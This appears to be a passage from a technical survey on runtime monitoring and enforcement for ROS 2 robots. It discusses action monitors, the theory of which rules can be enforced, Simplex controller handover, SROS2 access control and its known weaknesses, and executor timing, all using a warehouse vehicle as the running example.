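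*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the tool to handle an action as a whole. The developer names the action once in the configuration file, and the generator creates all five checks. The monitor uses each goal's unique ROS 2 identifier to link the messages about that goal. The monitor adds a goal to its table only after the server accepts the goal and the oracle approves that acceptance. The entry stays until the monitor passes on an approved result or the server confirms a cancellation.

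The table is needed because an accepted goal runs on the server, independently of the messages about it. If a feedback message shows the robot entering a forbidden aisle and the monitor drops that message, the client no longer sees the problem and the robot drives on. To stop the robot, the monitor has to send a cancellation with the right identifier. Even a rejected request needs more than silence, since the client would wait indefinitely for an answer. The monitor therefore responds differently at each stage:

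| Message that breaks the rule | What the monitor does | What happens to the robot's job |
|---|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | Tells the client that the goal was rejected, without calling the server | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Asks the server to cancel, then tells the client that the goal was rejected | It may already have begun |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goals concerned and withholds the message | It ends if the server cancels it |
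| Request for a result | Returns "status unknown" | It continues |
| Result from the server | Returns "aborted" | It is already over |
| Request to cancel | Returns a rejection | It continues |
| Server's response to a cancellation | Repeats the cancellation and returns a rejection to the client | It ends if the server cancels it |

The row on cancel requests needs care because an operator's attempt to stop the robot is also a message, and a badly written rule could block it.

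Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the extension on a simulated Husky A200, a wheeled base, with a robot arm and gripper. The base used Nav2, a standard ROS 2 navigation package, and the arm used MoveIt 2, a standard package for planning arm movements. Neither package tracks what the other is doing. The monitor received messages from both and enforced three rules:

```
G (request to navigate → arm stowed or in carrying pose)
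G (request to move arm → no navigation active)
G (request to open gripper → no navigation active)
```

In one scenario, the robot began a five-metre drive with its arm folded, and a program then sent a request to unfold the arm. Without the monitor, the arm moved during the drive, but the monitor stopped the request from reaching the arm controller. In the other scenario, the robot picked up a box and set off, and after two metres a program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when unmonitored but held it when monitored. The drive continued in both monitored runs because rejecting one goal does not affect another.

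These runs show that the mechanism works, but they test the rules only lightly. Neither scenario included a navigation request with the arm in a forbidden pose, so the navigation rule never had to block anything. The three rules also leave a gap if a program asks the arm to unfold while the robot is standing still and a navigation request follows before the arm has visibly moved. The monitor allows the first request because no navigation is active, and the second because the arm still counts as stowed. The robot then drives off with its arm unfolding. A fourth rule forbidding navigation while an arm goal is active would close the gap, and the monitor's table of goals already holds the kind of information that rule needs.

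Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the monitor's overhead in a separate benchmark. For each goal, a server computed a short series of Fibonacci numbers and sent the growing series as feedback. They varied the number of client-server pairs (1 to 20), the goals per pair (1 to 20) and the length of the series (2 to 20), which gave 7,600 conditions. They ran each condition five times with the monitor and five times without.

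The monitor slowed runs by a median factor of 6.52 and added a median of 0.885 seconds per run. For a single pair, each further goal added about 5 to 8 milliseconds. At the largest setting, 400 goals took 0.877 seconds without the monitor and 8.766 seconds with it, almost 20 milliseconds more per goal. The monitor added more time to longer series because they produced more and larger feedback messages, each of which had to wait for the oracle. Spreading the same goals over more pairs also increased the time, by up to about 17% for the longest series, although part of that increase also appeared without the monitor.

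The slowdown factor is a poor guide to how much monitoring would delay a robot that drives for several seconds per goal. A Fibonacci goal at the largest setting took about 2 milliseconds without the monitor, so almost any check would multiply its duration. The warehouse vehicle needs more than 3 seconds to drive five metres, so 20 extra milliseconds would lengthen the drive by less than 1%. A real drive may produce much more feedback, though, which would increase the delay.

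In other respects the benchmark was undemanding. Its oracle approved every message without evaluating any rules, and the client always waited for one goal to finish before sending the next. All checks in a monitor share one connection to the oracle, so concurrent goals could delay each other, which the benchmark did not measure. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to test concurrent goals and to port the ROS side from Python to C++.

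### What blocking can and cannot enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind, however fast it is. The theory began in computer security in 2000, when Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the steps so far. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

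In this theory, a rule is a set P of permitted executions, each a finite or infinite sequence of steps. P is a safety property if every forbidden execution σ contains a point of no return:

```
if σ is not in P, then for some i,
no continuation of the first i steps of σ is in P
```

"The gripper never opens during a drive" meets this definition because nothing that happens later can undo the opening. "The vehicle eventually reaches shelf 14" does not meet it, because the vehicle might still arrive no matter how long it has been driving. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation, and blocking messages could not get the vehicle to the shelf anyway.

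A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop the clock from reaching it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues generalized this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an action it can prevent. For example, it can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because a clock tick causes the violation.

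The FRET rule for the warehouse vehicle is in the same category as the deliveries, because it requires the vehicle to be slow within one second of someone coming near, and the monitor can't control the passing of time or the vehicle's momentum. To make the rule enforceable, the developer has to rewrite it as a rule about commands: while someone is within two metres, no command above 0.3 m/s may reach the wheel controller. A monitor in the message path can guarantee this, but whether the vehicle slows down in time depends on its brakes and on how suddenly the person appeared.

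Another option is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. A monitor that limits the vehicle to 0.3 m/s everywhere never has to react to people, but every trip takes about five times as long. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) expresses this trade-off as two requirements. The first, soundness, is that everything the monitor outputs obeys the rule. A monitor that blocks every command is sound but useless, so the second requirement, transparency, is that the monitor preserves the meaning of any behaviour that was already acceptable.

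Ligatti and colleagues also studied monitors that do more than terminate a program. A suppression automaton can drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. A ROS monitor suppresses an action when it withholds a command. If it replaces a 1.5 m/s speed command with a 0.3 m/s one, it suppresses the first command and inserts the second.

Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, by holding actions back until it is clear how a sequence will end. A monitor for a shop could hold a delivery order until the payment arrives, and the customer would hardly notice. Holding works badly for a robot because the robot keeps moving. If the monitor holds a command for half a second while the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, the robot moves 75 centimetres and the command no longer fits its position. Ligatti and colleagues have a stricter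 standard, which they call precise enforcement, for cases where delay changes the meaning of an action. It requires the monitor to pass on each acceptable action before it checks the next.

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) deals with programs that interact with their surroundings in a continuous cycle, as a robot's controller does. The enforcer may edit only events that would break the rule, and it may not halt the program or delay an event. It can edit both the program's inputs and its outputs. On the warehouse vehicle, the wheel controller would then get a command every 50 milliseconds whatever the planner does, and the monitor would only determine which command. The theory assumes that the enforcer reacts instantly, which no ROS 2 node does.

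### Handing over to a trusted controller

Editing single commands works when there is an obvious safe substitute, such as a lower speed for a vehicle on a flat floor. But a drone may fall if the monitor replaces a bad command with a stop command, and a car on a motorway should not simply stop in its lane. These machines need a whole course of action as the substitute, which a separate controller can supply.

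Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified or tested thoroughly, and a switch between them. The capable controller drives the robot as long as the simple one could still bring it to safety. Just before that stops being true, the switch gives control to the simple one. A learned planner can be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument depends on the simple controller, the switch and the sensors they use.

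On the warehouse vehicle, the simple controller could brake in a straight line at 1.5 m/s². Suppose the switch uses a laser scanner to check the distance to the nearest obstacle every 50 milliseconds. If it leaves the planner in charge, the vehicle may travel another 7.5 centimetres before the next check, and it then needs 75 centimetres to stop. The switch must therefore hand control to the simple controller if a stationary obstacle is closer than about 83 centimetres. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.58 metres in the same 1.05 seconds, which raises the threshold to 2.4 metres. These figures leave out sensor and computing delays.

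Unlike the rules above, the rule for this switch has to predict where the vehicle could be at the next check and whether the simple controller could still operate it safely from there. That requires a model of the vehicle and assumptions about how people move. If the model underestimates the risk, the switch acts too late, and if it overestimates the risk, the vehicle brakes for people who were never in danger.

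SOTER on ROS, from 2020, brings this approach to ROS. Paltrinieri and Ferrando describe it as a language-based architecture for protecting distributed mobile robots. The developer declares the two controllers and the safety conditions, and the framework switches between the controllers. It can also return control to the capable controller once the robot is well clear of danger. The threshold for returning control has to be stricter than the one for taking over, or the robot would alternate between braking and accelerating at the boundary. A related design, Safe-ROS, separates the normal controller from safety functions that engineers can verify independently.

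A ROS 2 developer could build the switch as an intercepting monitor that subscribes to both controllers and publishes one set of commands. If the planner can also publish directly to the wheel controller, its commands will conflict with the simple controller's braking commands.

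## Whether every command passes through the check

A launch setting routes the warehouse vehicle's planner commands through the intercepting monitor by renaming the topic, and ROS 2 does not protect that setting by default. If a technician starts the planner from an old launch file, its commands go straight to the wheels on cmd_vel instead of to the monitor on cmd_vel_mon. If the leftover joystick program is publishing 1.5 m/s on cmd_vel while the monitor publishes 0.3 m/s, a simple wheel controller follows whichever command arrived last.

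Components can also ignore the renaming. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) lists it among the settings that code inside a node can change for itself. Renaming therefore works only for components that cooperate, and the vehicle needs access control for the others.

### Turning the launch setting into a rule

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes the DDS security extension as five plugins: authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. ROS 2 uses the first three, and a set of tools called SROS2 creates the keys and files they need.

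Each protected process runs in a security enclave, which consists of six files. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page, three of them identify the process: its certificate, its private key, and the certificate of the authority that vouches for it. The other three cover permissions: a signed governance file with rules for the whole network, a signed list of what this process may do, and the certificate of the authority that signed both.

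The warehouse vehicle's maker would act as the authority and sign a certificate and a permissions file for each process. When two processes discover each other, they exchange these documents, and each checks the other's signatures against its own copy of the authority's certificate. If the planner then tries to connect to the wheel controller on cmd_vel, the wheel controller's middleware finds no such permission and refuses the connection. The check also runs at the receiving end, so it does not depend on the planner's launch file.

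Developers can write the rules in a format set out in White and Fazzari's *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (2019), which SROS2 translates into the files that DDS requires. The central part of the vehicle's policy could look like this:

```xml
<enclave path="/planner">
  <profiles>
    <profile ns="/" node="planner">
      <topics subscribe="ALLOW"><topic>people</topic></topics>
      <topics publish="ALLOW"><topic>cmd_vel_mon</topic></topics>
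    </profile>
  </profiles>
</enclave>
<enclave path="/monitor">
  <profiles>
    <profile ns="/" node="monitor">
      <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
        <topic>people</topic>
        <topic>cmd_vel_mon</topic>
      </topics>
      <topics publish="ALLOW"><topic>cmd_vel</topic></topics>
    </profile>
  </profiles>
</enclave>
```

Two more enclaves would let the detector publish to the `people` topic and the wheel controller subscribe to `cmd_vel`. The policy doesn't need to forbid the planner from using `cmd_vel`, because a process may do only what its file explicitly allows.

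In the ROS 2 tutorial *Setting access controls*, a node with permission to publish on one topic starts normally but fails to start if someone renames that topic at launch. On the vehicle, a planner launched without its topic renamed would likewise fail to start instead of driving unmonitored.

This protection depends on two environment variables. The first turns on security, which is off by default even if all six files are present. The second determines what happens when a file is missing or invalid. By default, the node starts anyway, without security. It refuses to start only if the second variable is set to "Enforce".

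The wheel controller's own enforcement setting is therefore especially important. If enforcement is off and the controller's files are missing, it will start unprotected. It then cannot decrypt the monitor's commands but can still receive commands from any other unprotected program, such as the joystick. The governance file determines how protected nodes treat participants that have not proved their identity, and the vehicle's file should exclude them.

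The same rules keep out a monitor that the maker has not registered. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Setting up security*, a listener without valid security files starts normally but receives no messages, because the sender encrypts them. Anyone adding a monitor to a secured robot needs a signed certificate from the robot's owner. The monitor must also use the same DDS product as the robot, since ROS 2 does not support secure communication between different vendors' implementations. Zenoh has its own tool for generating access rules from SROS2 policies.

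### What else the policy has to cover

A node could move the vehicle or defeat its monitor without using the velocity topic. The monitor's inputs need the same protection as its output. If any node is allowed to publish on the people topic, a faulty one could send an empty list while the detector is correctly reporting someone in the aisle, and the monitor would let the vehicle drive at full speed.

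The policy format has separate permissions for requesting a service and replying to requests. If the monitor is a managed node, a program with permission to request its state-change service can deactivate it, which has the same effect as a crash. The reply permission can ensure that only one node offers a given service.

Actions also have two permissions, one for calling an action and one for executing it. If the wheel controller offers a docking action in which it drives the last metre by itself, a program with permission to call that action can move the vehicle without sending anything on cmd_vel. The call permission covers everything a client does, so in this format an operator's program that is allowed to cancel goals is also allowed to start them. Cancellation is a separate service underneath, so a developer could allow a program to cancel goals but not start them by editing the DDS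 file by hand.

Parameters, the settings a node exposes, have no permission type of their own. Other nodes read and change them through services. If the monitor stores its speed limit as a parameter, a planner with access to the service that sets it could raise the limit from 0.3 to 1.5 m/s, and every command would still pass through the check.

Wildcards make these rules shorter but riskier. The tutorial's example gives the node talker access to every name that matches `*/talker/*`, so that it can manage its own parameters. The equivalent pattern for the planner, `*/planner/*`, would match `rt/planner/cmd_vel`, the DDS name for the ROS topic `/planner/cmd_vel`. If the wheel controller listened on that topic, the planner could command the motors directly. White and Fazzari suggest discouraging wildcards in general, because a pattern meant for topics and services can also grant access to actions.

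To draft an access policy, a developer first needs to know which topics exist. Xia and colleagues built a tool that searches source code for them and tested it on 123 ROS 2 packages. It found 92.6% of the 539 topics that the researchers had identified by hand, missing about 40, and about 3% of its results were false. The tool saves much of the work of drafting a policy. If the policy denies access by default, a node that uses a topic missing from the policy fails visibly instead of gaining access.

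### Communication inside one process

ROS 2 developers often load several nodes into one process for speed. But a DDS participant can have only one security identity, so all the nodes in the process normally share one enclave. White and Arguedas (2020) acknowledge in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves* that code in one node can then use permissions intended only for another. If the planner and the monitor share a process, the planner's code can publish on cmd_vel with the monitor's permission. Explicitly denying this in the planner's profile does not help, because a denial overrides every permission in the enclave and would also stop the monitor from publishing.

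Separate enclaves within one process would not solve the problem either, because the nodes share memory. A programming error in the planner could overwrite the monitor's stored speed limit without sending a message. The monitor and the wheel controller therefore each need their own process, although this is somewhat slower.

Nodes in one process can also exchange messages without the transport, through a feature called *intraprocess communications*. According to Soragna, Oxoby and Goel (2020), the client library chooses the route each time a node publishes. If the feature is on and all known subscribers are in the same process, the message never reaches the transport. In a demonstration from the ROS 2 tutorial *Setting up efficient intra-process communication*, the sender and receiver print the same memory address, which shows that the library passed the message without copying it.

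An outside monitor can still observe such a topic by subscribing to it. The library then delivers each message inside the process before sending a copy through the transport, so the monitor receives it slightly later than the nodes inside. The monitor misses messages sent before it connected, unless the publisher keeps old messages for late subscribers. A program that captures network traffic without subscribing would find nothing, because only a subscription from outside the process makes the library send a copy.

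### Shared memory and GPU buffers

Processes on the same computer can communicate without a network. Fast DDS, the default transport, has for several years passed messages between them through shared memory, a region of the computer's memory that both processes can access. A monitor on the same machine can still find the publisher and receive its messages as an ordinary subscriber, but a tool that captures traffic at the network card misses them.

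Fast DDS also has a more direct method, data sharing, in which a subscriber reads the publisher's stored messages in place. ROS 2 turns this off by default, according to a copy of its Fast DDS documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

Running the monitor under its own user account makes it harder for other programs to interfere with it, but the monitor may then miss messages sent through shared memory, because by default only the user who created a shared-memory region can access it. Early versions of shared-memory communication did not work between users, so developers had to switch to the network protocol UDP. A team that separates accounts should test that the monitor still receives every message.

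Lyrical Luth, the 2026 release, added a faster route for large data such as camera images. An image that a program produces on a graphics processor (GPU) no longer has to go through main memory to reach another program that also uses the GPU. The transport sends a descriptor in place of the image. The descriptor can be at most 4,096 bytes, according to the ROS 2 documentation page *About rosidl::Buffer backends*, while a colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels takes about 2.8 million bytes.

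The descriptor contains no image data. For CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing, its definition in the ROS 2 source code lists items such as the buffer's size, the GPU's number, the publisher's process ID and the path of a local socket. The ROS 2 tutorial *Writing a rosidl::Buffer backend* explains that the receiving process gets access to the memory through that socket, outside the ROS 2 transport.

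A monitor can still receive the images as ordinary bytes when the publisher uses GPU buffers. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Using rosidl::Buffer backends* page, each subscription receives ordinary bytes unless it opts in to GPU buffers. The publisher's code is the same in both cases. But delivering ordinary bytes requires copying each image from the GPU. For ten such images a second, this means copying about 28 million bytes per second.

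A monitor that opts in can avoid that copy only if it runs on the same computer, uses the same GPU and belongs to the same user. Otherwise it receives ordinary bytes. A monitor with its own user account therefore still receives the images, but more slowly. The feature covers only topics, so services and actions work as before. When Lyrical came out, the feature worked only with Fast DDS, and Open Robotics said that Zenoh support would follow.

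A monitor that records evidence should save the image itself rather than its descriptor, because the descriptor points to memory that belongs to the publisher, which may soon reuse it.

Access control still applies to a topic with GPU buffers, because a subscriber needs permission to connect. But the pixels travel outside DDS, so DDS encryption covers only the descriptor. The pixels' protection depends on the operating system and the graphics driver.

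### Routes around ROS 2 security

The wheel controller sends signals to the motors, perhaps through a serial port or a vehicle bus. Any other program with permission to open that port can send its own signals. These signals are not ROS messages, so subscribers don't receive them and DDS can't block them. Linux can restrict the port to the wheel controller's user account, but only if someone configures it to do so.

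DDS Security also relies on a secure operating system to protect its files and libraries. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) points out that DDS Security does not keep checking whether its components are still intact. The paper demonstrates two attacks, one on the encryption library and one on the configuration file that locates sensitive data.

Anyone who has the authority's private key can sign a new policy. SROS2 creates this key in the same folder structure as the files the robot needs. White and Arguedas say developers should remove it before copying the rest to the robot.

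Commands can also bypass the check through a bridge to the original ROS. The original system has no comparable access control, and the bridge relays messages between topics that have the same name on both sides. If the bridge is allowed to publish on cmd_vel, every program on the old side can in effect publish there too. Xia and colleagues confirmed this kind of bypass in a camera application, where a node without the necessary permission could still send commands to the camera driver. On the warehouse vehicle, the maker could allow the bridge to publish only on cmd_vel_mon, so that commands from the old system would also go through the monitor.

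### Weaknesses in SROS2 and later fixes

The most systematic analysis of SROS2 is by Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. They reduced the communication code to 23 key functions, built a formal model of how these interact, and had a model checker search for states that violated six requirements. One requirement was that a node's actual permissions must always match those that the owner had set. The search found four weaknesses:

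- Old permission files stayed valid after the owner issued new ones.
- A running node kept its old permissions until it restarted.
- Default settings exposed some information about which nodes were communicating.
- Permission files, including those in official examples, revealed more about other nodes than their holders needed to know.

Deng and colleagues confirmed the weaknesses in simulation and on physical robots. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled one robot in a group. Their method cannot rule out other weaknesses.

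The weaknesses involving outdated permissions matter most for a monitor. Suppose the maker discovers that the joystick program has permission to publish on cmd_vel and revokes that permission. The program may keep its access until it restarts, or longer if it can still load the old permissions file. A fault in a learned planner is unlikely to trigger this weakness, but malicious code in a third-party package could exploit it.

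Some fixes followed in 2022. According to Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security*, the Humble release added support for certificate revocation lists, which name certificates that nodes should no longer accept. The researchers' suggested mitigation was adopted in July, according to their project page, *secure sros2*. Their paper describes the mitigation as documentation for a manual procedure, with no complete automatic solution yet.

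Updating permissions on a running robot is still difficult. According to an open issue in OMG's *DDS Security* tracker, version 1.2 of the standard has no mechanism for renewing certificates and permissions across vendors without a shutdown. The ROS 2 tutorial's sample permissions are valid for ten years, which avoids frequent renewals but means that a mistaken permission could stay valid for that long unless someone revokes it.

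Xia and colleagues found a more basic problem in 2025. SROS2 ties an enclave only loosely to the program meant to use it, so a process that obtains another's security files can impersonate it. The warehouse vehicle must therefore prevent the planner from reading the monitor's private key. Separate user accounts and file permissions can do this, but SROS2 does not set them up.

They also criticized SROS2 for leaving messages from a topic's permitted publishers anonymous. This matters little for cmd_vel if the monitor is its only permitted publisher, but more for shared topics such as /tf, on which many nodes publish the positions of a robot's parts and surroundings. In a simulation with Autoware, the self-driving software, false messages on /tf shifted the car's estimated position. A monitor that uses /tf to measure the distance to a person would have the same weakness.

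Tenable's *CVE-2024-29450* describes a severe access-control flaw in ROS 2 Humble, but notes that several third parties dispute the report for lack of evidence.

### How many robots have security switched on

Nobody appears to have published a count of deployed robots that use SROS2. In 2026, a security engineer asked on a forum about security monitoring in warehouse fleets (RoboticsTehnologis, *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?*). The only person who replied gave no figures and said that the Open Source Robotics Alliance was about to start work on ROS security.

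Indirect evidence suggests that many robots run without ROS 2's security features. These are off by default, and their setup tutorials are marked "Advanced". According to Deng and colleagues, developers never widely adopted the security extensions for the original ROS. Encryption also adds processing to every message. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes this as especially important for walking robots that exchange control messages 100 to 1,000 times a second. It is less of an obstacle for the warehouse vehicle, at 20 commands a second.

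Many ROS 2 projects, however, need access control. Xia and colleagues examined 54 open-source projects and found that 45 used packages from outside developers, often for key functions such as planning. A buyer of a monitor should therefore ask for evidence that enforcement is on, for instance by watching whether an unregistered program can publish on cmd_vel.

### Which layer provides which guarantee

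On the warehouse vehicle, complete mediation would need support from several layers:

| Guarantee | What provides it |
|---|---|
| The monitor can subscribe to the planner's commands and read their fields | ROS 2 message types and the transport, if names and delivery settings match |
| Only the monitor can send commands to the wheel controller over ROS 2 | DDS Security or Zenoh's access control, with a correct policy and enforcement on |
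| The planner cannot change the monitor's memory or use its private key | Separate processes, user accounts and file permissions in the operating system |
| Only the wheel controller can open the connection to the motors | Device permissions in the operating system |
| The vehicle can stop even if its main computer is under an attacker's control | Separate hardware that can cut power to the motors or apply the brakes |

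The Linux administrator account, root, can normally read every key, stop every process and open every device. If the planner runs as root, it can undo the separation that the access-control policy depends on, even though the policy is correct.

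## How long a check takes and what ROS 2 guarantees about time

A correct access policy sends every command through the warehouse vehicle's monitor, but the monitor must still process each command before the vehicle moves too far. Two schedulers determine when the monitor can run. The operating system, usually Linux, shares the processor among threads and can pause one thread at any moment to run another. Within a ROS 2 thread, the executor chooses which waiting callback runs next. Researchers have studied operating-system schedulers for decades, but they first analysed the ROS 2 executor in 2019 and found that it matched no scheduling algorithm in the literature, according to Casini and colleagues.

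### One round of the default executor

A developer who starts a node with the usual function, spin(), gets the single-threaded executor, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Executors* page. It works in rounds:

1. At the start of a round, called the polling point, the executor asks the middleware which callbacks are ready and stores them in a wait set.
2. It runs these callbacks one at a time in a fixed order. Timers go first, then subscriptions, service requests, service replies and custom events. Within each type, the callback that the developer registered first goes first.
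3. When the wait set is empty, the next polling point follows.

The executor never interrupts a running callback, though Linux can pause the whole thread. A message that arrives just after a polling point waits until the current round ends, even if it is more urgent than everything still in the wait set.

The middleware shows the executor only whether each queue has messages waiting, not how many. Each callback runs at most once per round and takes one message, leaving the rest in the queue.

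Suppose the monitor reads the wheel speed at 100 Hz and handles several other busy topics, so each round of callbacks takes 30 milliseconds. Three speed messages arrive in each round and the monitor handles one, so the queue grows by two. A queue of ten is full after five rounds, or about 150 milliseconds, and the monitor then loses two of every three messages. If the middleware discards the oldest messages to make room, the ones the monitor checks are about 100 milliseconds old. A faster speed check would hardly help, because the other callbacks take up most of the round.

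The vehicle's 20 commands and 10 lists of people per second don't cause such a backlog, because at most one of each arrives in any 30 milliseconds.

Timers have no queue, so the executor can drop firings when it is busy. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (Bell, Teper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three timer callbacks keep the executor busy for 23 time units. By the next polling point, one timer has fired twice more, but the executor runs its callback once and drops the other firing. A monitor that measures time by counting its own timer ticks would then underestimate how much time has passed. Ten ticks of a 100-millisecond timer could take longer than the one second that a rule allows.

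Casini and colleagues describe this behaviour for releases from Foxy (2020) to Iron, including the widely used Humble. They report that Jazzy moved towards running callbacks in order of arrival, but they are unsure whether later releases will keep that change. According to the developers' forum thread *The ROS 2 C++ Executors*, the limit of one message per round remained after the Jazzy rework. The documentation for Lyrical still describes one flag per queue.

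The documentation says that timers lost their priority with the Eloquent release, but the forum thread and Casini and colleagues still put them first. The documentation may be referring to a different change in Eloquent, which made timers wait for a polling point.

### From a person in the aisle to a stop

Engineers use several measures of delay. Response time is the time from when a callback, or a chain of callbacks, becomes ready until it finishes. Reaction time starts earlier, with an event in the world such as a person stepping into the aisle, and ends with the robot's response. Data age is how old a sensor reading is when the system produces an output from it. A monitor can have a short response time even if the robot's reaction time is long.

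On the warehouse vehicle, let the monitor receive both the lists of people and the planner's commands, and replace a command with a stop when someone is too close. With illustrative figures for a slow but plausible case, the delays add up like this:

| Step | Delay | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The person appears just after one camera frame and has to wait for the next | 100 ms | 15.0 cm |
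| The detector runs its neural network | 80 ms | 12.0 cm |
| The list waits for the monitor's current round to end | 30 ms | 4.5 cm |
| The monitor evaluates its rule | 8 ms | 1.2 cm |
| The next command arrives, and the monitor replaces it with a stop | 50 ms | 7.5 cm |
| Total before braking | 268 ms | 40.2 cm |

Braking takes another 75 centimetres, so the vehicle stops about 1.15 metres from where it was when the person appeared.

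The check accounts for 3% of the delay. Making it instantaneous would shorten the stopping distance by 1.2 centimetres, and ROSMonitoring's checks already took less than a millisecond at low message rates. The monitor could cut up to 7.5 centimetres by publishing a stop at once instead of waiting for the next command and replacing it. Lowering the top speed would help much more. At 1 m/s, the vehicle would travel 27 centimetres before braking and 33 while braking, for a total of 60.

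By the same figures, the vehicle can act on an image that is up to 268 milliseconds old, which equals the longest reaction time. The monitor finishes evaluating the list from one image 118 milliseconds after the camera takes it. It finishes the list from the next image 100 milliseconds later, when the first image is 218 milliseconds old. A command that passes just before then still depends on the first image, and the wheels follow that command for up to 50 milliseconds more.

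According to Casini and colleagues, Günzel and others proved that the longest reaction time and the greatest data age are equal once a system has warmed up, under very general assumptions about its scheduling. This is useful because a monitor cannot record when a person entered the aisle, but it can calculate the age of an image from its timestamp.

### What a timing proof needs

The 30 milliseconds of waiting in the table is not a worst case. The list might arrive just after a polling point and then come last in the following round. For a monitor with a processor core to itself, the true limit follows from the executor's rules. Let C₁ to Cₙ be the longest times that its n callbacks can take:

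```
length of a round ≤ C = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ
response time ≤ 2C          if no earlier message is in the queue
response time ≤ (k + 2)C    if k earlier messages are in the queue
```

A round can't be longer than C because each callback runs at most once in it. A message waits at most one round for the next polling point, and the executor finishes processing it by the end of the following round. Each earlier message in the same queue adds one more round.

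If C is 30 milliseconds, waiting and checking can together take 60 milliseconds, instead of the 38 in the table. The planner's next command must go through the same executor, which can take another 60 milliseconds. The longest reaction time is then 100 + 80 + 60 + 50 + 60 = 350 milliseconds, and the vehicle travels 52.5 centimetres before it brakes.

Response-time analysis is the general form of this calculation. Casini and other colleagues published the first version for ROS 2 in 2019. It does not need a core reserved for the robot's software. Instead, it uses a supply-bound function, which gives the least processor time a thread can receive in any interval of a given length, and an arrival curve, which gives the most messages that can arrive in such an interval. The analysis then finds the longest response time within a period of continuous work. For a chain of callbacks, the basic method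 adds up the response-time limits for the individual callbacks.

The analysis gives a limit on delay that the robot will never exceed if the assumptions hold, but this limit can be far above any delay measured in tests. Later work used such an analysis to tune the software of an autonomous racing car. The tuning lowered the calculated limit by up to 50.2% but the longest measured delay by only 19.8%.

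The assumptions are demanding. The analyst must know the longest execution time of every callback. According to Casini and colleagues, the literature assumes C++ code, whereas developers often write learned modules in Python. The transport must also have a maximum delay, and seven of the twelve methods Casini and colleagues compare leave out DDS. Bell and colleagues also rule out callbacks that start new threads or wait for input, and they assume no delay between the end of one callback and the release of the next.

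Several of these assumptions are harder to meet with a neural-network detector. Its callback usually sends the computation to a GPU and waits for the result. ROS 2 has no built-in way to manage GPUs, so nodes submit their work without coordination. On a drone running ROS 2, researchers found that tasks queued for busy hardware, slowed each other down and missed deadlines. If the warehouse vehicle's maker measured the 80 milliseconds when only the detector was using the GPU, the figure may not hold once a second network uses the same GPU.

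One proposed remedy, PAAM, sends all GPU requests through a server that orders them by priority. It shortened the end-to-end delay of critical chains by up to 91% and includes a worst-case analysis. Another, ROS-Llama, lets the developer set a delay limit for each chain, then estimates execution times on the running robot and adjusts Linux's scheduling to meet those limits. This suits modules whose worst-case execution time is unknown, although an estimate from past runs cannot rule out a slower run.

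The ROS community's Physical AI SIG has a *Training & Execution Pipeline Working Group*, coordinated by a BMW engineer, that aims to standardize real-time capable executors for trained policies. The group's page does not yet list a roadmap, priorities or milestones.

The monitor is easier to analyse than the detector because a few comparisons in C or C++ have a known longest execution time and need no GPU. A developer may therefore be able to prove a time limit for the check while having only measured times for the network it checks.

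### Executors with several threads

ROS 2 also offers a multi-threaded executor, which can run callbacks in parallel. By default this makes little difference within a node, because ROS 2 puts all the node's callbacks into one group and never runs two callbacks from that group at once. A developer can let the speed check run alongside the others by moving it into its own group or by declaring the shared group reentrant, which allows its callbacks to overlap. Two checks might then read and change the monitor's stored values at the same time.

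This executor can also starve a callback, so that it is ready but never runs. Teper's *Multi-Threaded Executor Task Starvation Fix* describes two timers in one group that should alternate, but one can run repeatedly while the other waits. The threads share a wait set and refill it while the group is busy, so the higher-priority callback can return to the set before the lower-priority one gets its turn. If a monitor's heartbeat and its rule check were two such timers, the heartbeat could continue even though the check had stopped.

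*Thread Carefully* (Teper, Kuhse and colleagues, 2024) presents a fix for Humble, which Teper was still adapting to newer code at the time of the forum post. The single-threaded executor does not starve callbacks in this way.

A monitor is safer when the urgent callbacks have their own executor on their own thread. The developer can then tell Linux to run that thread before others. The ROS 2 documentation describes this technique for control loops. The Autoware Foundation's *Comparison of Real-Time Performance with Other ROS 2 Executors* notes that the default executor has no function for assigning priorities to individual callbacks, a limitation this technique works around.

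### Queues of events

In 2023 ROS 2 gained an experimental executor that uses an events queue instead of rounds. Each message or expired timer adds its own entry to the queue, and the executor handles the entries in order of arrival. In Bell and colleagues' example, it runs the timer callback that the default executor drops. When wheel speed arrives at 100 Hz, three messages produce three entries, and the monitor checks all three if it has enough processor time.

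That version did not work properly with simulated time, which developers need for testing. Lyrical replaced it with the Callback Group Events Executor, which works with simulated time and can also use several threads. Open Robotics says the new executor uses 10% to 15% less CPU than the older executors.

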